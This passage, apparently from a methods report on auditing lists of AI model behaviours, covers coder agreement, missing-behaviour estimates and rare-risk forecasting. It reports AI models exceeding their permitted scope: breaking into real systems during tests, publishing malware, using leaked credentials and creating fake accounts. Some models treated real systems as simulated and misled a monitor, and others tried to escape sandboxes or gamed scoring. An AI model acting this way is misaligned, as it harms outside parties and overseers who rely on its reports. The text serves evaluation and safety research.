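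Kappa is also imprecise when few transcripts show the behaviour. By a standard approximation, the 0.56 in the example has a typical error of about 0.13, so the true value could easily be 0.4 or 0.7. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, in the manual for the coding software ATLAS.ti, suggests having enough material that chance alone would produce five agreements on each code. That takes about 4,100 transcripts for a behaviour that each coder marks in 3.5% of them, and 800,000 for one that each coder marks in 1 of 400.

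For a singleton category, kappa shows only whether both coders marked the one transcript. It is 1 if both did and 0 if only one did.

A single kappa for the whole list avoids these problems only by hiding the rare behaviours. Suppose the coders give each of the 400 transcripts one label. They agree on all 376 transcripts in the 22 common categories and disagree on all 24 in the 18 singleton and doubleton categories. If the common categories are about equally frequent, kappa is about 0.94, even though the coders never agreed on a case of any of the 18 rare behaviours.

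*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* therefore advises checking the agreement figure for each category. Averaging those figures brings the problem back, as *Psychological Dimensions of AI Implementation in Taekwondo* warns about its own results. That paper favours raw agreement for codes that only one or two participants mentioned. For a rare behaviour in an audit, the number of transcripts both coders marked and the number only one marked are more useful than either measure.

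Many papers describe kappa values in words. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate", 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". They called these divisions completely arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale by McHugh, on which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak" and 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". The 0.56 in the example is therefore moderate on the first scale and weak on the second. Neither scale accounts for how serious a wrong label would be. A kappa of 0.6 might be enough for tracking needless apologies, but not for tracking leaks of customers' addresses.

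### Agreement about a list that has gaps

Two coders who learn the same codebook learn to look for the same things. If the model does something that the codebook doesn't mention, both coders will probably choose the nearest label, or none, and this counts as agreement. Their agreement score can therefore be high even if they both miss the same behaviours.

Gaps in the list can even raise the agreement score. If coders keep confusing two behaviours, merging them removes the disagreement, and so does deleting an entry that nobody applies consistently. Either change raises kappa but leaves a shorter list that describes less of the model's behaviour.

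Coders using MAST, a list of failures in multi-agent systems, agreed with a kappa of 0.88, but that figure doesn't show which failures the list leaves out. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures of agent systems from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. They judged that 63% of these failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST, and that 39 of the 50 they examined individually didn't fit it. Part of the reason is that they also count faults outside the agent, such as a web service that stops responding, which MAST was probably never meant to cover.

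Auditors can measure agreement about what belongs on a list only if the coders work without one. Each coder reads the same transcripts and writes a separate list, and the auditors calculate the any-two agreement between the lists. Agreement tends to be lower than hoped. Usability experts who watched the same recordings shared only 50% to 60% of the problems they found.

A test that takes less work starts from the finished codebook. The auditors remove a few entries, give the shortened version to a coder who has never seen the full one, and ask the coder to write "none fits" when no entry applies. Suppose they remove five entries whose behaviours appear in 20 transcripts. If the coder writes "none fits" for 12 and files the other 8 under the remaining entries, the coder has mistaken new behaviour for listed behaviour in 40% of cases. Unlike planted behaviours, these occur naturally, but behaviours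 that nobody has noticed yet are probably even harder to recognise.

### Scores that follow rounds of discussion

Hayes and Krippendorff set conditions for the data used to calculate any reliability score. The coders must follow the same instructions and work independently, and the transcripts should be at least roughly a random sample of the material being studied. Others should also be able to find similar coders elsewhere, because the aim is to show that strangers with the same codebook would produce the same labels.

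Many teams instead code some transcripts, argue about their disagreements, revise the definitions and repeat until the agreement score is good. This is a sound way to improve a codebook, but the final score only measures agreement among the people who revised it. They have settled the hard cases in conversation and may remember decisions that nobody wrote down.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out research projects from the first hypothesis to the written paper. Three experts labelled the records of 50 of the 800 projects and revised the list of failures between rounds. The list now has 45 patterns, and the experts reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round. The paper describes only one sample of 50, so they had probably discussed the same records in earlier rounds.

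The researchers used the experts' labels to check an AI judge, which labelled all 800 records. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75 for the individual patterns and 0.83 for four broad causes, and it found 81% of the cases the experts had marked. A simpler judge, which made a single pass over the transcript and couldn't open the agent's files, had kappas of only 0.53 and 0.62, respectively.

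These are good results for the common failures. But the most common pattern occurred in 660 of the 800 records, and the rarest, "review score hacking", occurred in one. A random sample of 50 has only a 6% chance of including that record, so the 0.85 is almost certainly no evidence about the rarest pattern. Fei and colleagues give no separate agreement figures for the four causes, but they say they are less confident in labels about an agent's reasoning than in labels that they can confirm from its files.

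Coding new transcripts tests whether the definitions work on cases that nobody has discussed. Adding a new coder who has only the written codebook tests how much the earlier agreement depended on conversation. Auditors who have the resources should do both at once.

In a pilot by Li, Bahsoon and Chen, kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of fine distinctions. They revised the codebook and froze the rules. An experienced programmer and the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 then labelled the whole collection, with a kappa of 0.72 for failures taken from research papers and 0.81 for those from GitHub. Finally, a fresh coder, who had trained on separate material and couldn't see any earlier labels, coded 80 of the failures from papers and 150 of those from GitHub. Kappa between this coder and the programmer was again 0.72 for the papers, but only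 0.65 for GitHub.

The lower figure may be partly chance, since the second person coded a sample. Another possible reason is that the team used keyword searches and a language model to suggest candidate labels. If the programmer saw these suggestions, the programmer and DeepSeek may have agreed partly because of them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar risk in *Failure as a Process*. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, and two people separately checked every draft against the full record. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the kind of label. But both people started from the same draft, so both could easily have missed an agent error that the draft left out.

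Li, Bahsoon and Chen also tested the list itself by freezing it and then coding 69 failures from 12 newer papers. Of these, 68 fitted an existing type. If the 69 were a random sample, up to about 7% of further failures could still fall outside the list, at 95% confidence. This limit would be higher if failures from the same paper resemble each other.

Some of the types are also very broad. Of the GitHub failures, 77 have only the label "Non-Agentic Failure (General)", and a list with such a general entry can fit almost anything. An auditor should report the cases in these entries separately, because they may include new behaviours.

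### Requiring coverage as well as agreement

One recent method makes coverage a condition for accepting a list. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a program that writes a list of an agent system's failures from the system's own transcripts. Four language models then apply the list to five transcripts that the program didn't use to write it. To pass, the list needs an average kappa of at least 0.75 between pairs of models and coverage of at least 0.70. Coverage here seems to mean the share of identified errors that at least one entry describes. If the list fails, the program merges, adds or redefines entries and tries again, for up to five rounds.

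The two conditions work well together, because deleting an entry that the models disagree about may raise kappa but will tend to lower coverage. A list of a few entries as broad as "reasoning mistake" could still meet both conditions. AdaMAST also calculates kappa on broad areas of failure, so the models can pass while disagreeing about individual entries.

With a minimum coverage of 0.70, a list can pass with no entry for 30% of the errors found. That may be good enough for AdaMAST, which is meant to help developers improve their agents. In one test with a coding agent, a list from AdaMAST raised the share of software problems solved from 50% to 70%, although the share also reached 68% with MAST's fixed list. An auditor would need a much higher minimum. Coverage also leaves out any error that all four models missed or only one reported.

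The four models discuss their labels and share notes between rounds, so they don't meet Hayes and Krippendorff's condition that coders work independently. Cemri and colleagues state that the test shows consistent use of a list, not its correctness. To test correctness, they compared the models' labels with those of human experts on 117 transcripts and got a kappa of 0.725 for broad areas. In a related comparison, four different models from three developers agreed with the experts better (0.682) than four copies of one model did (0.625).

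### How wrong labels change the estimates

Mistakes in the rare categories do the most damage, because the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates depend so heavily on singletons and doubletons.

Suppose a second coder rereads the audit's 12 singletons and decides that 4 of them are variants of behaviours already on the list. For example, the coder may count "invents a manager's approval" as another false report of finished work. If the auditors had already seen each of those listed behaviours at least three times, f1 falls from 12 to 8 and f2 stays at 6. The missing mass falls from 3% to 2%, and the estimated number of missing categories falls from 12 to 8² / (2 × 6), or about 5.

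The result depends on where the 4 transcripts really belong.

| What the second coder finds | f1 | f2 | Missing mass | Missing categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 12 | 6 | 3% | 12 |
| 4 singletons are behaviours seen three or more times | 8 | 6 | 2% | 5 |
| 4 singletons are really 2 behaviours, seen twice each | 8 | 8 | 2% | 4 |
| 4 singletons each belong to a different doubleton | 8 | 2 | 2% | 16 |
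| 4 new behaviours are hidden in common categories | 16 | 6 | 4% | 21 |

In the fourth row, correcting the labels makes the list look less complete by count, because four categories that had been seen twice are now seen three times.

In the last row, the coder makes the opposite mistake and files new behaviours under old categories, as AuditBench's agents did when they mistook growing enthusiasm for flattery. This mistake is much easier to make. The 4 wrong singletons were a third of all the singletons, but 4 hidden behaviours are only about 1% of the 376 transcripts in common categories, so a coder who gets 99% of those transcripts right can still distort the estimates as much as the last row shows.

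If the auditors make both mistakes equally often, f1 stays at 12 and the estimates are correct, but the list contains 4 entries it shouldn't and lacks 4 it should have.

False singletons are a severe problem for biologists who identify microbes from their DNA, because a misread sequence can look like a new species that occurs only once. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, report that singletons can make up more than 60% of the species in a sample. They propose ignoring the observed number of singletons and estimating the true number from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. The simplest version of their formula is 2 × f2² / (3 × f3), where f2 and f3 are the numbers of species seen exactly twice and exactly three times. On average, it gives a lower limit for the true number of singletons.

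If the constructed audit had three categories seen exactly three times, the formula would give 2 × 36 / 9 = 8 singletons instead of 12, which would be weak evidence that about four of the 12 are false. With two such categories it would give 12, and with four it would give 6. Because one category more or fewer changes the result this much, the formula is unreliable for an audit of 400 transcripts.

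Discarding all the singletons does not solve the problem either. Some DNA programs do this, and Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024) warn in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used* that Chao1 then produces meaningless results. Some lists of AI failures have the same problem. Both Fei and colleagues and Li, Bahsoon and Chen added entries for unlisted behaviours that recurred, which tends to keep singletons off the list, so a missing mass calculated from either list would be unreliable.

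### Which transcripts to code twice

*Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines* points out that biologists can hardly ever tell whether a particular singleton is real, but auditors can reread the transcript to check. They should have a second coder label every transcript behind a singleton or a doubleton, which is 24 transcripts in the constructed audit. At four hours each, as in Liu and colleagues' study, this takes about 96 hours, compared with 1,600 for coding all 400 a second time.

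The second coder shouldn't know which transcripts these are, because someone who expects to find an unusual behaviour is more likely to report one. The auditors can mix the 24 with transcripts from the common categories, some of which they need to recheck anyway. If 4 of those 376 transcripts contain a new behaviour that was missed, a random sample of 100 has a 71% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 200 has a 95% chance. It also helps if coders describe what happened in their own words before they choose a label, so that any unusual detail is recorded even when the label is wrong.

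When the two coders disagree, a third person can reread the transcript and decide using the written rules for merging and splitting. Dropping every behaviour that only one coder reported would delete real singletons along with the false ones, though it would be simpler.

Rereading a case can reveal that it may fit better under another pattern. Fei and colleagues list one case of "review score hacking", but they concede in their notes that no agent deliberately exploited an automated reviewer and that the case overlaps with two other patterns. One of these, in which an agent validates its results in a circular way, occurred in 552 records. An auditor would probably move the case there, which would leave the list without any singletons.

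After the corrections, the auditors should recalculate the estimates and publish the new figures alongside the originals, with the number of singletons that changed. If a third of the singletons changed, as in the example, the labels on the other transcripts probably need checking again too.

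## What risk remains from rare, severe and hidden behaviours

Even if every label in the constructed audit is correct, the auditors should expect about 3% of further conversations to show a behaviour that isn't on their list. That is about 30,000 in every million, or between about 6,000 and 54,000 allowing for sampling error. Most of the unlisted behaviours may be harmless, such as an odd way of ending a poem, but a few could be disastrous. The missing mass would be the same whether or not any of them were.

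### Probability and harm

Residual risk is the expected harm from unlisted behaviours. To calculate it, multiply the probability p that a conversation shows a behaviour by the harm s that the behaviour does each time, and add up the results:

residual risk per conversation = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

The missing mass is only p₁ + p₂ + …, with severity left out.

Suppose an agent wipes a company's database in one conversation in 100,000, at a cost of $1 million. This adds 0.001 percentage points to the missing mass, but $10 to the expected cost per conversation. If the other unlisted behaviours occur in 3% of conversations and cost $1 each time, they add 3 cents to the expected cost per conversation.

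A random sample of 400 transcripts has a 0.4% chance of including one in which the model wipes a database. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the auditors would need about 300,000 transcripts. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed four hours per case. At that rate, reading the transcripts would take 1.2 million hours, or a year's work for about 600 people. A program could read them far more cheaply, provided it recognised the behaviour.

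Auditors can try to estimate residual risk the way they estimate missing mass, by adding up the harm in the transcripts behind the singletons and dividing by 400. If each of the 12 singletons did $1 of harm, the estimate is 3 cents per conversation. The true figure, which includes the rare wiped database, is about $10. The method is right on average across many audits, but no single audit of this size would come close to that figure. In 99.6% of audits the sample contains no wiped database, and the estimate is about 3 cents. In nearly all the others the wiped database is a singleton, and the estimate is about $2,500.

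The 400 transcripts would also look the same if the wiped database cost $1 billion. A behaviour's severity doesn't affect how often it turns up in a sample, so auditors can't put an upper limit on the severity of unseen behaviours by counting the ones they have seen. Even if they knew the missing mass exactly, they would have to get that limit from facts about the system. For example, if an agent has a spending cap and can't reach anything else of value, so that no conversation can cost more than $500, then unseen behaviours with a missing mass of 3% can cost at most $15 per conversation on average.

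### Forecasts for behaviours that have a name

If auditors can name a rare behaviour, they don't have to wait for it to turn up. A single reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but every prompt has some underlying chance of producing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and use it to forecast what will happen with far more prompts than they test:

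1. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. They take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −log(−log p).
3. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The theory of extreme values gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
4. They extend the line to estimate the highest probability among, say, 90,000 prompts.

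They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they calculated the chance that a model would reply with one particular sentence of instructions. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Over a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been off by a factor of thousands. Many of those were probably forecasts of chances too small to matter, because the average error in absolute terms was under two percentage points.

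Jones and colleagues also show that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing out the instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary. They gave several models 313 harmful requests without using any attack technique. When Llama 3.1 8B always produced the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

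Drawing 10,000 replies per request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling, which needs fewer. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies common, then corrected for the alteration by weighting each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each was 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's rate of harmful replies is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about that size from 500 replies, while an ordinary sample of 500 would have only a 5% chance of containing any harmful replies.

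The rates depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. Auditors who test only one wording of a request can therefore badly underestimate how often a listed behaviour occurs.

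Both methods measure the risk from behaviours that somebody has already named. Jones and colleagues need a definition to check replies against. Angell and colleagues need a judge that recognises the harm, and examples of it to build the altered model. An auditor can use these methods to estimate the rate of a listed severe behaviour that has never appeared in the sample, which is much better than assuming the rate is zero. But neither method could have found Calculator Hacking before someone thought of it. A judge told to look for "anything seriously harmful" might catch some unlisted behaviours, but only those that it recognises and the altered model produces.

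The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering.

### What a clean benchmark can establish

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful replies on a benchmark. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result like this should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two possibilities: that the model's harm rate is p, or that it is half of p. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

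((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If a model complies with none of them, the odds that its compliance rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result lowers the odds of a rate of 1 in 1,000, rather than half that, by a factor of only 1.3. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, again compared with half that, the odds change by less than 1%.

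The table shows how many clean prompts Kaur calculates are necessary to meet three standards of evidence.

| Standard | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

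If a test of 100,000 prompts finds no harmful behaviour, that result can't halve the odds of harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for such harms and rely on other evidence. But the 100,000 prompts are an assumption, and the threshold falls proportionally as the number of prompts rises. With the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed, the threshold would be about one in a million.

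The severity of a harm determines how strong the evidence of safety must be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, Kaur shows that the evidence should divide the odds that it is unsafe by 100. The number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of this harm ratio, so a ratio of 10,000 requires twice as many prompts as a ratio of 100. A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many. Rarity therefore accounts for most of the difficulty with rare catastrophic harms.

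In Kaur's comparison, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1% than a run with one failure. But a model with a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average, so a single failure is also evidence of a lower rate. If testers can reproduce that failure, it still proves that the model is capable of the behaviour.

All these figures assume independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

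Kaur extends the calculation to adaptive testing, in which a red team chooses each attack based on the last reply. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how likely the campaign was to succeed if the model is dangerous and how likely it was to succeed if the model is acceptable. If these probabilities are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the probabilities are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires the success rate against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. These percentages are illustrations, because Kaur didn't measure any real campaigns.

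A campaign of a hundred attacks counts as one trial, because each attack depends on the ones before it. To repeat the trial, a different team has to start from nothing. Testers also need a model known to be dangerous to measure the first probability. They can make one by planting a behaviour, but only a behaviour that somebody has thought of. Kaur thinks the most important open question about these limits is whether adaptive testing can find very rare harms with much less effort than the table implies.

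### Behaviours that need special conditions

A clean result applies only to the population the prompts came from. Kaur points out that a model could misbehave in nearly every real conversation and still pass if the test hardly ever included such conversations.

Some behaviours have almost no chance of appearing in a sample because the conditions that trigger them are rare. A behaviour's overall rate is the probability of those conditions multiplied by the probability of the behaviour when they occur. Suppose a model misbehaves 80% of the time in a situation that arises in one conversation in 10 million. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 8 in 100 million conversations, so a random sample of any feasible size will almost certainly miss it. If a new product then makes the situation arise in one conversation in 1,000, the misbehaviour becomes 10,000 times as common, even though the model hasn't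 changed.

Some behaviours appear only under a particular condition. The condition can be a trigger, as in the planted behaviour that appears only when users say they work at Anthropic. It can also be access to a new tool, since a model can't send fraudulent emails until it has a way to send email. Some behaviours appear only late in a long task, and others depend on whether the model treats its situation as real or as a test.

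Several of these conditions occurred together in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into the systems of real organisations during a capture-the-flag exercise, a cybersecurity test in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released models have.

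In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing malware on PyPI, a public site where programmers share Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter a security company's live database. The model kept writing that everything it had reached was simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. They judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly judged only 1% to be real during the run.

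The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In another of the incidents, the model started looking for targets elsewhere only after the target machine shut down automatically at 24 hours, so a shorter test would have missed this behaviour. Long runs also weakened the effect of instructions. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between.

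### What ordinary transcripts could have shown

Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model went beyond the scope of the test. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by going out of scope.

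The apparent frequency of such behaviour depends almost entirely on where auditors look for it.

| Transcripts | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million, mostly from Anthropic's training and testing | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 test runs that could have reached the internet | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 43 AISI runs of Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 | 21% |
| 150 simulated exercises with Mythos 5 | about 123 | 82% |

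The rows aren't strictly comparable because they cover different models and use different definitions of harm, and because an AI auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour in the simulated exercises. But these differences can't explain most of a gap this large.

If auditors had drawn 400 transcripts at random from the 481 million, they would have had about a 1 in 170,000 chance of including one of the seven runs. If they had drawn 400 from the narrower set of 141,006, the chance would have been 1.7%, and they would have needed about 55,000 transcripts for a 95% chance. Sampling customer conversations would have found none of the incidents, because they happened in internal tests.

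Training transcripts could have shown milder versions of these behaviours. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Late in Mythos 5's training, a classifier found mild biased reasoning in 2% of episodes, so a random sample of 400 would have contained about eight cases. In many of the episodes the classifier found, the model broke an instruction because it expected the tests not to check whether it had complied. A more specific warning sign appeared in about 0.025% of episodes, in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. A sample of 400 would have had about a 10% chance of including one of these.

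An inventory built from these transcripts could therefore have had a well-supported entry for biased reasoning, but nobody reading the entry's examples would have predicted that the model would upload malware to a public repository. Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in earlier reports, and it concludes that the incidents were more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment.

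If the list has a single entry for biased reasoning, the incidents don't add a new one. If publishing malware needs its own entry, as the earlier rule about severe behaviours requires, the list had a serious gap. Either way, the auditors would have underestimated the harm, so they also have to ask how much worse each listed behaviour could become with more time, more access or fewer safeguards.

### When a model treats its situation as a test

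In the simulated exercises, two newer models did much better than Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and both did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results predict for real situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better. The reason could be improved training, or the models could be recognising an evaluation.

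A model that expects a score may behave better in a test than it would with real people, but one that thinks nothing is at stake may behave worse. Auditors therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

Two of the four models in Anthropic's incidents, including Mythos 5, called their surroundings fake while attacking real systems. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the AISI incident. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They sensibly advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

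### Searching from a hypothesis

Auditors who can guess the conditions for a hidden behaviour can search for those conditions instead of the behaviour. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched for runs in which its own models had reached the internet. The company began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day.

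The search was quick because internet access leaves traces, such as web addresses, that a program can find without analysing what the model was doing. But it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for such traces and had Claude review the 9.2 million that had any. It found no further incidents as severe. This is good evidence about attacks over the internet in those transcripts, but it provides almost no evidence about harmful behaviour that leaves no such traces.

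A hypothesis can also become a new test. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models attacked the platform, but a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring attacked the platform in 38% of runs.

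That last model is the comparison Kaur asks for, because it shows that the test can draw out the behaviour. If a dangerous model would attack in 38% of runs and an acceptable one never would, ten independent runs without an attack would divide the odds that the tested model is dangerous by more than 100. But a model trained to misbehave may not be a good stand-in for one that learned to do so by accident, which would weaken this inference.

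### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also compare what a model writes with its internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. In the Mythos 5 run, 234 actions came with text that called the surroundings simulated. For 44 of these actions (19%), the tool's descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. The descriptions can include invented content, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. The researchers also knew which run to examine and what question to ask, so the result doesn't show that they could have discovered the behaviour this way.

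A simpler check is to hide the model's reasoning from the coder. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as permissible. When the reasoning was hidden, it flagged about 50%. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have detected nothing if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Auditors who use programs to code transcripts should run them with and without the reasoning, and read the cases where the labels differ.

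### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test. After one developer publishes a report, others can search for the same behaviour in their own models, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. But a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

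The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, partly because Claude had often written that the real internet was a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. An auditor who had accepted the July explanation might have had the network settings corrected without adding any behaviour to the inventory.

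## Deciding whether to proceed and reporting how complete the list is

An audit may produce half a dozen figures on the list's completeness, some reassuring and some not, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on the list. That decision is easier to defend if the auditors chose their measures and thresholds before they saw any results.

### What to report, in order

1. Name the decision that depends on the list, and the result that would change it.
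2. Describe the sampling frame: the product, dates, languages and accounts, the number of conversations per user and the settings of the model. Show the grain by publishing the codebook with its rules for merging and splitting.
3. Freeze the codebook, draw a fresh random sample of a size fixed in advance, and report how many of its transcripts show an unlisted behaviour.
4. Give f1 and f2 for the sample that produced the list, the missing mass with its interval, and the lower bound on missing categories. If a second coder changed any singletons, give the figures before and after.
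5. Give the length of each independent team's list, the overlap, and whether the teams read the same transcripts.
6. For each rare category, give the number of transcripts that both coders marked and the number that only one marked.
7. Report the share of planted behaviours that the search recovered, separately for each kind.
8. List what the frame excludes.

Exclusions are easy to under-report because nobody has data about them. They should include kinds of use, such as business accounts or uploaded files, and conditions that no transcript contained, such as runs longer than a day or tools the model will get next month.

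A small team that can't do all eight should keep the fresh sample and the exclusions, and drop the second team first. Using the overlap between two teams' lists to estimate how much is missing takes a lot of work, and the estimate tends to be too low.

### Choosing a threshold

Reading another transcript is worth the money as long as

missing mass × value of finding a behaviour > cost of reading a transcript.

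The value of finding a behaviour is the harm that listing it would prevent before the next audit. The missing mass at which to stop reading is the cost of reading divided by this value.

Suppose the model will handle a million conversations before the next audit, and each unlisted behaviour occurs in 1 conversation in 400 and does $1 of harm each time. If the developer can prevent all the harm from a behaviour once it knows about it, finding one is worth $2,500. If a transcript takes four hours to read at $50 an hour, reading it costs $200, and the auditors should stop when the missing mass falls below 200 / 2,500, or 8%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

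| Situation | Value of finding a behaviour | Cost per transcript | Stop below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $2,500 | $200 | 8% |
| 10 million conversations | $25,000 | $200 | 0.8% |
| A program reads and a person checks | $2,500 | $5 | 0.2% |
| $100 of harm each time | $250,000 | $200 | 0.08% |

If the estimate is 3%, as in the constructed audit, only the auditors in the first row should stop. A universal limit of 5% would make those auditors read more than they need to and let the other three teams stop much too early. It would also favour coarse lists, since dividing flattery more finely alone raised the same audit's missing mass from 3% to 5.75%.

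The dollar figures are guesses, but publishing them helps because a reader who thinks a false report of finished work costs $100 can redo the division with that figure.

This rule is no good for deciding whether to release a model that could do severe harm. The agent that wipes a database in 1 conversation in 100,000, at a cost of $1 million each time, would do about $10 million of damage over a million conversations. But the next random transcript has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing the behaviour, so reading it is worth $100, half of what it costs. The auditors would therefore be right to stop reading even though the company would be wrong to release the agent. A targeted test with a 10% chance of revealing the behaviour, however, would be worth up to $1 million.

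For severe harm, it makes more sense to start from the loss the company can accept. If that is an average of one cent per conversation, the company can tolerate a $1 million accident once in 100 million conversations. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million transcripts without an accident, so the company needs some other way to limit the loss.

### The decision on the 400 transcripts

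Suppose the auditors in the constructed audit have completed the checklist. Two teams separately read the original 400 transcripts, and the last 20 added no new behaviours. The auditors froze the joint list of 40 behaviours and then coded 400 fresh transcripts.

| Indicator | Result | What an auditor might conclude from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 transcripts of the search | no new category | the list is finished |
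| f1 and f2 | 12 and 6 | many behaviours have barely been seen |
| Missing mass, from f1 | 3%, roughly 0.6% to 5.4% | the list covers nearly all ordinary use |
| Missing categories (Chao1) | at least about 12 | the list is at most 77% complete by count |
| Fresh transcripts with an unlisted behaviour | 12 of 400, or 3%; upper limit just under 5% | the list covers nearly all ordinary use |
| Two teams' lists | 30 and 28 entries, 18 shared | about 7 behaviours are missing |
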